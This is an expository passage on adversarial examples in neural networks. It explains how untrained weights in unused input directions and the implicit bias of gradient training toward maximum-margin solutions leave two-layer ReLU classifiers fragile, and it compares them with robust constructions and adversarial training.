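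In a similar test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to separate even from odd handwritten digits, scaling the images so that the unit was 1. Gradient descent changed the networks' label for most of the 1,000 test images within a distance of a few units. These images have only 784 dimensions, so a few units are a noticeable part of their norm, which is 28.

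The agreement is only rough, and it does not show that trained networks are fragile for the same reason as random ones. A stricter test is to enlarge the images without changing their content. If the random-weight explanation holds, the relative distance should shrink as 1/√d. Vulnerability grew as √d in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, but not in Tanay and Griffin's regularised support vector machines. The difference may arise because training without a weight penalty leaves part of the initial random weights in place.

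### Directions that the data never use

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies adversarial examples when all the data lie in a linear subspace P of the input space. Photographs enlarged by copying pixels are one example of such data, because all copies of a pixel have the same value. Images whose border is always black are another.

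As with a linear classifier, gradient updates to a hidden neuron's weight vector lie in P, so the part perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value. This part does not affect the neuron's output on any training input, so it does not influence how the rest of the network trains and remains independent of everything the network learns.

An adversary who can leave P can use these untouched weights. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions perpendicular to P. If the initial weights have variance 1/d, each of the k output weights is ±1/√k, and a share q of the hidden neurons is active, the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of about

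√(qℓ/d).

If d = 10,000, the data fill 1,000 dimensions and half of the neurons are active, the length is 0.67. If training has raised an input's score to 5, a perturbation of length 7.5 perpendicular to P is enough to cancel it, provided the network is wide and stays nearly linear over that distance. The input itself has a norm of about 100. The perturbation leaves the input's position within P unchanged, so it is consistent if the true label depends only on that position.

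This source of fragility is easy to reduce. Shrinking the initial weights tenfold makes the required perturbation perpendicular to P about ten times longer. A penalty on large weights gradually removes the unused parts, as it does for linear classifiers. Either measure leaves the weights within P, where the network can still be fragile.

It is less clear how far this applies to real images. Few photographs lie exactly in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and even slight variation in a direction can cause training to adjust the weights there. A convolutional network also uses the same weights for a blank corner as for the centre, so the corner does not leave any weights untrained. The argument applies best to fully connected networks with little or no weight penalty.

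### Fragile solutions when robust ones exist

Removing the leftover random weights does not guarantee robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient training can lead to a fragile two-layer ReLU network even when a robust network of the same kind fits the same examples. They attribute this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

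Once a network labels every training example correctly, further training mainly makes its weights larger. Earlier work on ReLU networks showed that the direction of the weights then tends towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping y·N(x) at 1 or more for every training example, where N(x) is the network's score. For a linear classifier, this gives the maximum-margin hyperplane.

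The theorem assumes m training inputs of norm √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The proof is short if they are exactly perpendicular and the neurons have no constants. Let v_j be the output weight of hidden neuron j, and let s_ij be 1 if the neuron is active at input x_i and 0 if not. The first-order conditions state that

w_j = v_j Σ λᵢ yᵢ s_ij xᵢ,

where each λᵢ is at least zero, and is positive only if the score at xᵢ is exactly 1 or −1.

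Because the inputs are perpendicular, the signal that neuron j receives at xᵢ is w_j·xᵢ = v_jλᵢyᵢs_ij·d. A neuron can be active only if this signal is not negative. Neurons with a positive output weight therefore respond only to positive examples, and those with a negative output weight only to negative ones. Each negative example has a score of

−λᵢd Σ v_j² s_ij,

summed over the neurons with negative output weights. This must equal −1, because if it were any lower, λᵢ would be zero and so would the score. In the same way, each positive example has a score of exactly 1.

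Now take any positive example and subtract a small multiple η of the vector

u = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The move reduces the signal to every neuron with a positive output weight, so their combined contribution cannot rise above 1. The neurons with negative output weights received no signal before the move. They now receive a signal from η times each negative example, and each of these adds −η to the score. If there are m₋ negative examples, the new score is at most

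1 − ηm₋,

which reaches zero when η = 1/m₋. Since u has length √(md), the perturbation is at most √(md)/m₋ long. For classes of equal size, this is 2√(d/m). The same perturbation works for every positive example, and its reverse for every negative one if the classes are of equal size.

A robust network can use one neuron for each example:

N(x) = Σ yᵢ ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).

At each training input, the neuron for that input outputs 1 and all the others output 0. A perturbation must have length at least √d/2 to turn that neuron off or turn another on. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, the robust network withstands every perturbation shorter than 50, while every network that satisfies the first-order conditions can be fooled by a perturbation of length 20 or less.

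The constant −1 in the robust network stops each neuron from responding to weak signals. Training does not produce such constants. When a network is trained with constants, the first-order conditions make each neuron's constant equal to the sum of the coefficients that multiply the inputs in w_j, so a neuron that responds only to positive examples gets a small positive constant instead of a large negative one. In the proof, including constants only adds 1 to each inner product between inputs, which makes little difference in high dimensions. Even with the best scaling, the robust network's squared weights and constants add up to about 200 in this example, compared with 0.28 for a network that uses one neuron per class.

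The vector u also defines a linear classifier, which is the averaging estimator described earlier, up to scale. Its hyperplane lies √(d/m) from each training input, and no linear classifier has a larger minimum distance on these data. A trained two-layer network can therefore be at most twice as robust as the best linear classifier when the classes are equal in size. This complicates the explanation that Fawzi and colleagues gave in 2015, because the family of networks is flexible enough to contain a robust solution, but gradient training leads to one that behaves much like a linear classifier.

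### From separate examples to clusters

A training set of nearly perpendicular examples is unusual, because no example helps to predict another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) replaces the single examples with clusters whose means are nearly uncorrelated, so the training set can be large. The trained network is still fragile, even though it labels new inputs from the same clusters correctly.

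The main change in the proof is easiest to see when all the examples in a cluster are identical. The coefficients λᵢ of the cluster then act together like the coefficient of a single example. With k clusters of norm √d, half of them in each class, the perturbation has length at most 2√(d/k), however many examples each cluster contains. The adversary moves the input slightly towards every cluster of the other class, and the network adds up the small signals. With only one cluster per class, there are no small signals to combine, and the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two means.

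### Real images and adversarial training

The requirement that inputs be nearly perpendicular is strict. The proof of Vardi and colleagues requires d − mp to be positive, where m is the number of training examples and p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training inputs. For inputs with random directions, p is somewhat larger than √d, so m can grow only roughly as √d. At d = 10,000, d − mp typically becomes negative after about 30 examples. With that many examples, even the bound for exactly perpendicular inputs is 37, not far below the robust network's 50. The difference between the trained and the robust network becomes large only in much higher dimensions.

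Unprocessed images violate the condition. For the images that Fawzi and colleagues scaled to norm 1, the average distances between neighbours of opposite classes correspond to inner products of 0.74 for the digits and 0.92 for the photographs, compared with zero for perpendicular images. At these values, mp exceeds the squared norm with only two images. Subtracting the average image would reduce the inner products, but images of similar objects would remain correlated. Allowing clusters relaxes the condition within a group of similar images, but different groups must still be almost unrelated.

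The proofs on implicit bias also describe the limit of very long training, for two-layer networks whose loss depends only on unperturbed examples. Adversarial training has a different objective. In the example with 100 perpendicular inputs, an attack of length 30 makes the maximum-margin network wrong on every training example, while the robust network remains right on all of them. The robust network therefore has a lower loss under attack, but not on unperturbed examples. The theorems do not establish whether gradient descent on the loss under attack would find the robust network. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the typical distance to the boundary about eightfold, so the network could represent a much more robust solution than the one ordinary training reached.
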